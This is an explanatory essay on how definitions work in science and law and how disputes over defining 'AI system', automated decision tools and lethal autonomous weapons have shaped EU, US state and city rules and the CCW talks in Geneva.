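# Disputes over definitions in AI governance, and how science has handled similar ones

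## What does a definition do in a science, and what does it do in a law?

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) applies to whatever its definitions cover, so lawmakers must decide what counts as an "AI system", a "frontier model" (roughly, one of the most capable models of its time), an "agent" (roughly, a system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal) or a system with "autonomy". They disagree about all four. Biology and medicine have had similar trouble defining "life", "virus", "species" and "death". Researchers and physicians in those fields have often managed with working definitions, which they adopt for a stated purpose and are willing to revise, without claiming to have found the essence of the thing. Some of these definitions have held up well, and others are running into problems.

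How good a definition is depends on its purpose. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), a commission defining the boundary between two nations may want precision above all, a supreme court defining "citizen" may want fairness, and a chemist defining gold wants accuracy. An objection strong enough to reject the chemist's definition can be irrelevant to the court's.

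### Reporting, stipulating, measuring, sharpening

Dictionary writers report how speakers already use a word, and their reports can be false. Mariscal points out in *Life*, an encyclopedia entry on attempts to define life, that "unmarried male" fails as a definition of "bachelor" because it also covers male dogs and baby boys. A stipulation is a decision to use a word in a certain way, so it can be judged only by whether it is useful. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, mentions the mathematical term "ring", which David Hilbert introduced for a kind of algebraic structure. The everyday meaning of "ring" does not make Hilbert's definition false.

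An operational definition fixes a term by the procedure that people use to apply it. The idea comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge failed, so he had to build new ones before anybody could state what the pressure was. Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, used length as his main example. To find the length of a house lot, a surveyor lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark and counts the repetitions. Bridgman held that the concept of length was nothing more than this, "synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". This view has two odd consequences. Nobody can lay rods to the moon, so astronomers time a beam of light instead, and because that is a different set of operations, it is strictly a different concept and ought to have its own name. The view also implies that a word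 has no meaning if there is no procedure for applying it.

Few people now accept operationalism as a theory of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that philosophers and psychologists commonly regard it as extreme and outmoded. But people still define terms by how they will measure them. Hitchcock, in a guide to definition, describes someone writing a labour force survey who drafts a question to decide whether a person without paid work counts as unemployed. A statistics office needs that question whatever unemployment may really be. Bridgman was also right to warn that a measurement that works well on familiar cases may mean something else, or nothing, on unfamiliar ones.

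In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described explication as replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for some purpose. The first step is to clarify, informally and with examples, which use of the old word is at issue, and the second is to set rules for the new concept. Carnap's stock example was "fish". The everyday word works well for a fishmonger, but biologists needed a different concept. Carnap called their replacement *piscis*, which roughly means a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate and so excludes whales.

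Carnap set four requirements for an explication. The new concept must be similar enough to the old one to replace it in the contexts that matter, and it must be more exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws. It should also be simple, although simplicity counts only when choosing between candidates that do well on the other three. All four are matters of degree, so one explication of "fish" can be better than another for a given job, but none is the single correct one.

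Brun works through the whole procedure with the comparison "harder than", which mineralogists use to classify and identify minerals. One mineral is harder than another if it scratches the other and leaves a visible mark. Any acceptable definition must make diamond harder than most other minerals. The scratch test is known to be imperfect, because some minerals resist scratching more on one face, or in one direction, than another. Brun judges this fault minor compared with the test's wide scope and ease of use. This is a working definition in the full sense, because users know what it is for and where it goes wrong, and they need not believe that hardness ultimately consists in scratching.

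The scratch test is also operational. A working definition need not be, although Mariscal's entry treats "operational" and "working" as two names for one thing. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round, and "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". This excluded Pluto but none of the other eight planets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* cites this as a largely unproblematic case, but many planetary scientists never accepted the definition. It is a working definition because it serves a purpose and astronomers can revise it. However, it does not include a measurement for deciding whether a neighbourhood has been cleared, so it is not operational.

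The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that anyone who answers a question about an everyday concept by supplying a scientific one has merely changed the subject. Carnap's similarity requirement, the vaguest of his four, is meant to prevent this. Similarity matters little in zoology, because fishmongers can keep using "fish" as they always have even if *piscis* means something different. It matters more in law, because people gain or lose rights when a legislature redefines "adult".

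### Concept, criterion and test

The word "adult" means, roughly, a person mature enough to run their own affairs. That meaning is the concept. Many legal systems use an age of 18 as the criterion, the condition that shows the concept applies. The test is the procedure for checking that condition, in this case looking at a birth certificate.

A problem can affect one layer and not the others. A forged certificate defeats the test but doesn't change the criterion. A very irresponsible man of 30 meets the criterion and passes any honest test of it, but the concept hardly fits him. Lawmakers can also change one layer alone. Parliament changed the criterion when it lowered the age of majority in England from 21 to 18, with effect from 1970, but nobody thought the meaning of maturity had changed.

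The scheme grew out of the debate over brain death. *Statutory Definition of the Standards for Determining Human Death* (Capron and Kass, 1972) distinguished four levels, from the basic concept through general standards and operational criteria to specific tests. *On the definition and criterion of death* (Bernat, Culver and Gert, 1981) used three: definition, criterion and tests. A later article by the same three, *Defining Death in Theory and Practice*, held that the criterion must be both necessary and sufficient, so that the concept applies to everyone who meets it and to no one else. A test is only a way of finding out whether someone meets the criterion.

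Being 18 or older is necessary and sufficient for legal adulthood, because the law makes it so, but not for maturity, because people mature at different ages. According to *Saving the debate*, a 2025 paper on death and personhood, Bernat also wanted a criterion to be measurable and fit for use in a statute. For adulthood, these demands conflict. Maturity itself would be necessary and sufficient, but no registrar can measure it. Age is easy to measure and write into a statute, but it misclassifies some people. It is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule is about, and 18 is a threshold, the point on the scale at which the category begins.

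Several AI laws use such a proxy, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in the format computers use for decimals.

### Vagueness, open texture and disagreement over values

In ordinary speech, "adult" is vague. A 17-year-old with a job and a rented flat is a borderline case. Competent speakers cannot agree on whether she is an adult, and more facts about her would not help them. A legislature can end this sort of dispute by setting a minimum age.

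In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a different problem, which he called open texture. People may agree on how to use a word in every case they have met and still not know whether it applies to a new one. Suppose a creature looks and purrs like a cat, but then grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. Past usage does not settle whether it is a cat. Margalit explains in *Open Texture* that no set of rules can settle a word's use in every situation, because nobody can envisage all the situations in which it might have to apply.

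Waismann thought of open texture as the possibility of vagueness, but *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises this equation as unjust. Whichever view is right, drafters can reduce vagueness by writing more accurate rules but cannot eliminate open texture that way.

The best-known example in legal philosophy involves both unclear cases that lawmakers can settle in advance and cases they can't foresee. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, which falls within the word's "core of settled meaning". Hart saw a penumbra of debatable cases around this core, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. A town council could easily settle those by listing them, but no council in 1958 would have thought to list delivery robots. Someone must have the authority to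 decide such cases later, whether a court, an agency or the council itself.

Some disputes over definitions persist however much precision and foresight go into them. In a 1956 paper, the philosopher W. B. Gallie called certain concepts, including art and democracy, essentially contested. People agree that such a concept stands for something valuable, but they disagree about what the value consists in and keep defending their own use of the word against others. Adulthood is slightly like this. One person thinks a daughter is grown up once she can weigh the consequences of her actions, while another thinks she is grown up once she supports herself. They may still disagree after seeing her birth certificate, her bank statements and a psychologist's report. Setting the legal age at 18 doesn't resolve their disagreement, but elections and contracts can go ahead without resolving it.

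These problems are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one does not work for another. More precise wording is the right remedy for vagueness, but if a committee offers it to people who disagree about values, each new draft will restart the argument because its wording favours somebody.

### Rules, standards and where to put the line

Lawmakers can also decline to draw a precise line. Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a ban on driving above 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. In a 1992 economic analysis, Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because someone must decide in advance how fast is too fast, but a standard takes more work each time someone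 applies it or gets advice on it. Rules therefore work better when similar situations are very common, and standards when cases are rare and varied.

The law on young people uses both fixed ages and individual judgement. Alcohol laws use an age because a bartender can quickly check a date of birth but can't assess maturity. English law leaves it to individual judgement whether a particular 15-year-old understands an operation well enough to consent to it, a question that arises less often and matters more.

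The drawback of a rule is that it fits its purpose poorly in some cases. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers things its makers did not mean it to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses things they did. Schauer (2008) recounts an example of over-inclusion from Lon Fuller's reply to Hart, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The council's ban on vehicles covers the truck without any vagueness, since anyone would call it a vehicle, but a truck on a pedestal hardly threatens quiet or safety, whichever the ban was meant to protect.

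An age limit wrongly excludes some people and wrongly includes others, and moving it reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that out of every 100 people aged 16 or 17, 70 are mature enough to sign a contract and 30 are not. A line at 18 wrongly excludes the 70 from the legal category "adult", while a line at 16 wrongly includes the 30. The line at 16 makes fewer errors. But if holding an immature teenager to a bad loan does three times as much harm as making a mature one wait, the 30 errors weigh as much as 90, and 18 is the better line. It becomes better once the first harm is more than about 2.3 times the second (70 divided by 30). No age limit can remove both errors as long as people of the same age differ in maturity. A better proxy than age would reduce them, and so would assessing people individually, though that would cost more. Arguments about where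 to draw the line are thus often about which mistake is worse, a question that more research on teenagers will not settle.

### Explanation and prediction, notice and enforcement

Scientists define terms in order to explain and predict. *Piscis* is worth keeping if a zoologist who knows that an animal belongs to the group can infer much else about it. If the inferences fail, zoologists can drop the concept or redraw it. In the meantime, two laboratories can use rival definitions if each states which one it uses.

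"Adult at 18" would be a hopeless definition by that measure, because nothing in a person's biology changes on the birthday and no general law of psychology begins to apply then. It is useful in law for other reasons. People can find out in advance whether a rule applies to them, which lawyers call notice. A 17-year-old, for example, knows the exact day she may vote. Officials can enforce the definition easily and will nearly always agree about the result. It also serves the rule's purpose tolerably well, since most people who are 18 or older are mature enough for what the law allows them.

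The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts law among the fields where explication happens. Brun would reserve the term for building theories, and treats making concepts exact for practical purposes as a related task with its own conditions of success. Brun's distinction is more useful for drafting a statute, because it makes clear that a definition borrowed from a science was written for a different purpose. Unlike a definition in zoology or mineralogy, a legal definition has to give notice to the people it governs, and a company can redesign a product to fall just outside it.

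## How do disputes over definitions slow AI rules or weaken them?

People who work on AI rules, from New York's city hall to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, have blamed delays on the difficulty of defining what the rules should cover. Sometimes the wording was the problem, but the parties usually also had a stake in what the rules covered, and some would probably have fought over any wording.

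### Delay: New York's task force

In late 2017 the New York City Council voted to set up a task force on the "automated decision systems" that city agencies used, such as software for assigning children to schools and detecting fraud. According to the AI Now Institute (2019), a research centre at New York University, no other US jurisdiction had created such a body. The task force's recommendations were only advisory (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019).

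New York City's task force on automated decision systems (ADS) got stuck on scope, according to O'Shaughnessy (2022) in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*. At one hearing, a city agency objected that the task force's definition might cover formulas in spreadsheets. The members had set out to address how the city used these systems, but by the end of their 18 months they were mainly trying to say which systems needed oversight. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reports that they never agreed on a definition, and in their own report they complained of the "absence of a shared language on ADS".

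The spreadsheet objection has some merit. An agency can turn down a benefit claim with a spreadsheet formula, so a definition that excludes all spreadsheets misses some of what worried the council. One that includes them all would require officials to list a large share of the city's files. Still, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), a New York privacy group, points out that a coalition of outside organisations had agreed on a definition by August 2018, 15 months before the task force reported.

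The task force also lacked information. At a public forum in April 2019, members confirmed that they still had no list of the systems the city operated, according to the same group's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019). Meredith Whittaker, a former member who co-founded AI Now, complained in WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* that the city had stonewalled requests for basic facts. With a list, the members could have classified the systems one at a time and left the general definition until later.

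These accounts come mostly from one side of the dispute. AI Now later published its own report on the affair, *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019). But the members publicly confirmed that the list was missing, and its absence would have delayed them under any definition. Agencies that preferred not to disclose their systems also had no reason to settle the argument about scope quickly. The definition caused real difficulty, but probably less than the city's reluctance to share information.

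### Bargaining: what counts as an "AI system" in the EU

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, defined AI by a list of techniques: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a third group that covered statistical approaches, search and optimisation. A list makes clear to companies what the law covers, but this one was very broad. Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *How VADER is your AI?*, objected that it covered all of optimisation, including a large mathematical literature unrelated to AI. They scored definitions in proposals from the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil on their fitness for regulation, and none passed. The scoring relied on their own sorting of examples into AI and non-AI, so it assumed an answer to the question lawmakers were arguing about.

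The legislators dropped the list. The definition in Article 3(1) of the final Act follows wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and has seven elements. Two simple programs show how these elements work.

The first is a spreadsheet formula that adds 20 per cent tax to a price. The second is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A lender feeds in records of old loans, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best match which borrowers defaulted. Suppose the resulting score is −3 plus 0.9 for each missed payment (these numbers are invented). The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of default, which is about 5 per cent for an applicant with no missed payments and 23 per cent for one with two.

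| Element of Article 3(1) | Tax formula | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based system | Yes | Yes |
| Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy | Barely: it recalculates unaided | Barely: it scores applicants unaided |
| May adapt after deployment | Optional | Optional |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Yes: work out the price | Yes: estimate the risk |
| Infers from input how to generate outputs | No: a person wrote the rule | Yes: the fitting procedure found the weights |
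| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Doubtful | Yes: a prediction |
| Outputs can influence physical or virtual environments | Yes, slightly | Yes: they affect who gets a loan |

The definition depends mainly on inference. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, supports leaving out the tax formula because it excludes systems that run on rules defined only by people. But this distinction depends on how a program's rules were produced. A clerk can type the lender's fitted formula into a spreadsheet cell. If an analyst had chosen −3 and 0.9 by judgement, the cell would be identical, but the Act would not cover it.

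On this reading, a logistic regression is an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), published in February 2025, four days after the Act's first prohibitions began to apply, suggest otherwise. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), the guidelines exclude basic data processing. They also exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, and give linear and logistic regression as examples.

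Yet the Commission accepts that these systems can infer, according to another law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression clearly falls within Article 3(1). In *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), lawyers at Data Protection Report could find no obvious logic behind the Commission's choice of examples.

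The exclusion of logistic regression is easier to understand as a concession. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission made it in response to a request. Lenders have used the method for decades, and the Act classes assessing creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. A lender whose model falls outside the definition has none of these duties. A lot of money depends on whether the exclusion covers credit models or only regression that speeds up some other calculation, and that is unclear.

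Simple methods can do a lot of harm. O'Shaughnessy cites the algorithm that British regulators used to set school grades in 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams. It relied on decades-old statistical methods, and the protests over it led senior civil servants to resign.

The European Commission issued the final version of the guidelines in July 2025. When it announced the first version, in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, it called them non-binding and promised to update them as new cases arose. The Commission's reading is therefore a working definition, and a lender that has relied on the exclusion risks losing it in the next edition or in court.

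### Would these laws cover a sundial?

Weitzel's 2025 survey, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, found that a quarter of the jurisdictions it covered use definitions under which a sundial would count as AI. The survey covers 100 policy documents from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Weitzel, an American legal scholar, found the documents through news reports, tracking services, law firms' client alerts, think tanks and searches by country, then coded every word of each definition by hand and grouped similar terms. Autonomy or decision-making appeared in 54 of the documents, learning or adapting in 46 and inference in 31, while 32 did not define AI.

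According to one argument, a sundial would count as AI under some definitions. Some require only an "engineered" system, and a sundial is engineered in the dictionary sense because its makers apply principles of astronomy. Others require inference, which in AI research means applying a model to an input to derive a new statement, and a sundial does this when it turns the angle of the sun into the hour.

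EU legislators tried to block this sort of reading by adding that inference must go beyond basic data processing. In reply, Weitzel cites Alan Turing, who showed that a machine can carry out any computation even if all it can do is read a symbol on a tape, change it, move one space, switch to another set of rules or halt. On this view, even the largest language model is basic data processing repeated a very large number of times.

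Parts of the charge are unfair. Weitzel never lists the jurisdictions that make up the quarter, and the article's introduction gives the same figure for a dollar-store calculator, which is much easier to mistake for AI than a sundial. The survey was meant to cover policies that governments had enacted or adopted, but its appendix includes a vetoed California bill, a Canadian bill that never became law and many national strategies, which impose no duties and can often do without a definition. Turing's result shows that complicated computations consist of simple steps, but the law may still be able to distinguish complicated computations from simple ones. Planning law distinguishes a house from a warehouse although builders make both out of bricks. A judge would also read a definition as a whole, including any requirement of autonomy, which a sundial doesn't seem to meet.

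Weitzel is more persuasive about the word "system", which none of the surveyed policies defines. Suppose an app for hiring outdoor workers relies on a weather app to estimate how many people to hire. The EU treats hiring as a high-risk use, so if the two apps count as one system, the makers of the weather app may have to meet the rules for high-risk systems because of a product they have never heard of. Modern programs routinely use each other's code and data, so the question of what counts as one system will come up often.

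Breadth on its own matters less, as Weitzel concedes, because most duties in the EU's Act apply only to high-risk uses. If the definition of "AI system" covers a word processor, the list of high-risk uses will usually exclude it, and little harm follows. Wrongly excluding a credit model is worse, because nothing later in the Act's high-risk rules can bring it back in. Critics who object that the definition covers sundials are therefore worrying about the less serious error, at least in a law built this way.

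Weitzel advises lawmakers to decide, for each field, whether a definition should risk covering too much or too little. A rule on autonomous weapons should err towards covering too much, since developers might engineer their way around a narrow one. It is acceptable for a rule on telemarketing to miss a few cases.

The evidence is weaker for Weitzel's claim that vague definitions are driving companies away from Europe. One of Weitzel's examples is Apple's 2024 decision to hold back AI features there, but Apple blamed a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

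### Evasion: employers who judge their own tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The law applies only if the tool's output substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. City officials interpreted this narrowly in their rules, so the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

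For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 373 employers without a posted audit might have no such tool, might have one they judge to be outside the law, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, because only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give to a score. The researchers called this "null compliance".

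Nearly all the audits that employers posted showed impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. American discrimination lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, though the study could not establish that.

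The city's three-part rule is weak because employers decide in private whether it covers their tools, and they have an interest in the answer. More precise wording would have done little to help, since the rule is already fairly precise. The city could have kept its definition unchanged and required employers to register any scoring tool they use, with reasons if they think it exempt.

### Copying: four families of definition

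Drafters seldom start from a blank page. Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook from the policy programme Aspen Digital that deals mainly with the United States, trace almost every AI definition in existing or proposed law to one of four sources:

- the US defence authorisation act of 2018, which defines "artificial intelligence" in five alternative ways;
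- the OECD's 2019 recommendation, which describes an "AI system" by what it can do;
- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in 2019, which covers any "automated decision system" that affects important decisions;
- the EU AI Act's category of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

Legislative staff told the editors that they often reuse a whole definition, or combine parts of several, even when the new law has a quite different goal. This is risky with the defence definition, which US drafters now adopt by reference more often than any other. It covers any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human" and any designed to act rationally. Defence officials needed a common vocabulary for planning and buying, and the breadth helped to justify spending on research. In a law that imposes duties, the same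 breadth burdens everyone the definition covers.

Definitions copied into law can also become outdated. O'Shaughnessy points out that the OECD's original definition mentioned only predictions, recommendations and decisions, so it arguably didn't cover programs that generate images or prose. Congress had already copied that wording into a 2020 statute, and MultiState's *What Is AI?* describes a Michigan bill that used it too. After ChatGPT was released in 2022, the OECD had to add "content" to its definition. According to Cavello and colleagues, the Algorithmic Accountability Act's definition didn't need a similar update because it had never depended on what the technology could do.

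Another inherited phrase limited AI to systems with "human-defined objectives". Weitzel objects that this would free a system from regulation once it began to pursue goals of its own. The OECD has since changed the phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives", but Weitzel thinks the new wording has the same fault. That seems too pessimistic for the EU at least, where a recital states that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose.

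Drafters copy definitions because they are short of time and because a familiar definition is easier to defend. Conflicts of interest explain little of the copying. Copying also helps companies that operate in many places, which would rather comply with one definition than with twenty. But it spreads mistakes too, and these became harder for American regulators to fix in 2024, when the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

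### Replacement: Colorado's two laws

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, with a definition of "AI system" similar to the OECD's. The law never took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed it on 14 May 2026 and replaced it with one that applies from 1 January 2027.

The duties in Colorado's 2024 AI law are more likely to explain why it failed than its definition is. Texas enacted an AI law in 2025 whose definition, reproduced in Weitzel's appendix, matches Colorado's almost word for word. The Texas law, which took effect in January 2026, mainly forbids certain intentional misuses, whereas Colorado's required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

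The new Colorado law changes what companies must ask about their software. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift of focus from the technology to its outcomes. The law covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output that someone uses to "make, guide or assist" an important decision about a person, in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. The output must also "materially influence" the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), this means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

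California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day but are much narrower, because they apply only where the technology substantially replaces human judgement. For example, a recruiter might see a software score for each applicant, understand it, weigh it against the CV and be free to ignore it. If the score sways the choice, Colorado's law covers the tool but California's rules do not.

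The argument in Colorado has now moved to the meaning of "materially influence". State officials consulted on a low and a high threshold for the phrase, 葉 (2026) reported in September in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. In October, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a narrower reading on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, while the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. The two sides want different amounts of regulation, so they would disagree about any term that set the law's scope.

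The new term is still an improvement, because whether a score affected somebody's job application is much closer to the law's purpose than whether the software "infers". But it has the same weakness as New York's hiring law, which is that the company using the tool is best placed to know how much the score counted.

### Laws that passed anyway

Legislatures, including those of the EU, Texas and Colorado, have often adopted definitions that experts disliked. California passed SB 53, its law on the most advanced models, while people were still arguing about how to identify them. China's rules on generative AI have applied since August 2023. Weitzel found no definition of AI in them, only a description of the services they govern, which generate text, images, audio or video for the public. New York State outlawed sexual deepfakes without defining AI. MultiState explains that legislators added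 images "created or altered by digitization" to an existing offence.

These examples suggest that a legislature that wants to act can usually find wording good enough to pass. The unresolved part of the dispute then moves to whoever interprets the wording. In the EU that was the Commission, in Colorado it is the attorney general's office, and under New York's hiring law it is largely the employers. Disputes over definitions may still stop some laws, but bills that die in committee leave less of a record.

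## Did the lack of a definition hold up the talks on autonomous weapons?

The lack of a definition does not seem to have been the main obstacle to starting treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, for most of that time without an agreed description of them. They adopted one by consensus on 4 September 2026, but when they met eleven weeks later to decide on the next step, they could not agree to negotiate.

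### From the 2013 mandate to the final session

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

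Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that in 2013 the parties asked their chairperson to convene informal meetings of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems". A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, even though it had not defined them. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty, a political declaration or something weaker.

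The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised as states commented on it. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft unfinished but good enough to negotiate on, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). They submitted the same statement to the parties' annual meeting that November. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* says officials had cut that meeting from three days to one. The meeting lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026. By the end of the group's final session, more than 70 states supported negotiating on the text.

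### Rival definitions

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts if an operator is watching and able to stop it, as long as it could proceed without them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar definition, based on autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, so a fairly simple machine can qualify. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view.

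Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much narrower definition in a 2017 manual, which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The manual then stated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". This was true only because no machine in 2017 could understand a commander's intent. Royal Navy ships at the time carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without an operator's input. The Phalanx, in service since 1980, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The ministry has since loosened its definition, though a 2022 manual still denied that the UK had armed autonomous aircraft.

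In 2018, China gave the expert group a list of five features that a weapon must have to count as autonomous. It must be lethal, carry out its whole task without human involvement, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of the circumstances or the target, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. A landmine has all of these features except learning. Few armies would want a weapon with all five, because it would endanger their own troops, and humanitarian law already forbids weapons that kill indiscriminately. That year China also announced that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but under its own definition the ban would have barely restricted China.

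### From the December 2025 draft to paragraph 25

The draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), followed the standard view. It described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator intervenes in those tasks. Three qualifications followed:

- A: a system still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.
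- B: a system still counts if someone can use it without killing, for example to destroy objects or cause injury.
- C: states may later change the description or exclude certain types of system.

Without qualification A, a state could argue that almost any weapon fell outside the category because a person had once typed in what it should look for. Qualification B dealt with the word "lethal", which comes from the group's mandate and, as Panama's delegate pointed out, has no legal basis in humanitarian law. Qualification C made the rest easier to accept, because a state that disliked the description could still hope to change it or get its own weapons exempted. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted that the rolling text did not cover AI software that helps people choose targets, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza.

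The version the group adopted in September 2026 is paragraph 25 of its final report. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary by the international lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, examines how the main sentence changed. The sentence now describes weapons and components "operating together" and does not require them to be functionally integrated. The Chair considered the meaning unchanged, but Sari doubts this. For example, a weather station may send data to a missile battery that could fire without it. The old wording clearly excluded the station from the weapon, but the new wording might include it. In a network, one drone might spot a vehicle, software elsewhere might classify it and a distant launcher might fire. An hour later, different equipment might fill each role. Sari warns that states might then have to carry out the legal review required for new weapons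 on equipment that is not a weapon.

The other addition to the main sentence requires that a system be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". On 31 August, South Korea proposed adding lethal force to the sentence, but Ireland objected that this would upset the compromise in qualification B, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session. The Chair recorded an understanding that reconciled the two positions. He explained at the last sitting before adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, so a weapon needs only the ability to kill. Since nearly anything that can destroy a vehicle can kill the people in it, the added words exclude very little.

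Qualification A changed the most. A new second sentence excludes a system from the category if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves chosen a "specific group of targets". The Chair's example was a particular formation that they had identified. If they specify only a class of targets, and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system is still covered.

This partly settles an ambiguity that Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces through years of the group's debates. Suppose an operator tells a weapon to attack enemy vehicles of a certain type, and the weapon finds one. If "selecting" a target includes choosing the type, a human took part in the selection, and hardly any weapon selects targets on its own. If it means only finding the individual vehicle, the weapon selected the target. The Chair's explanation fits the second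 meaning. Sari would put less weight on the words that link "identify", "select" and "engage", and more on how the operator and the machine divide the work.

Brazil, Pakistan and Ireland objected that the new sentence left a loophole. An operator may have identified a specific group of targets correctly at launch, but that identification becomes less reliable the longer and further the weapon flies. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", which would make clear that a human had picked every target in the group, but the Chair kept his own wording.

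### Four weapons

Britain's 2017 definition requires a weapon to understand intent, so none of the weapons below meets it. The results are less clear-cut under the Pentagon's wording and paragraph 25.

| Weapon | Pentagon's definition | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure-triggered landmine | Arguably yes | Doubtful: it may not "identify" anything |
| Missile interceptor in automatic mode | Yes | Yes, if it can kill |
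| Anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals | Yes, if it picks the radar | Yes, if it picks the radar |
| Loitering munition that circles until it finds a radar | Yes | Yes, unless its operators chose a specific group of targets |

Lundgren and Wood count landmines as autonomous weapons under the standard view, and a mine does attack without an operator. But a pressure plate reacts the same way to a soldier, a child or a cow, so it is hard to say that it identifies or selects a target. The Pentagon avoids the question by exempting mines from the directive that contains its definition. CCW states could do the same under qualification C, since they already have a protocol on mines.

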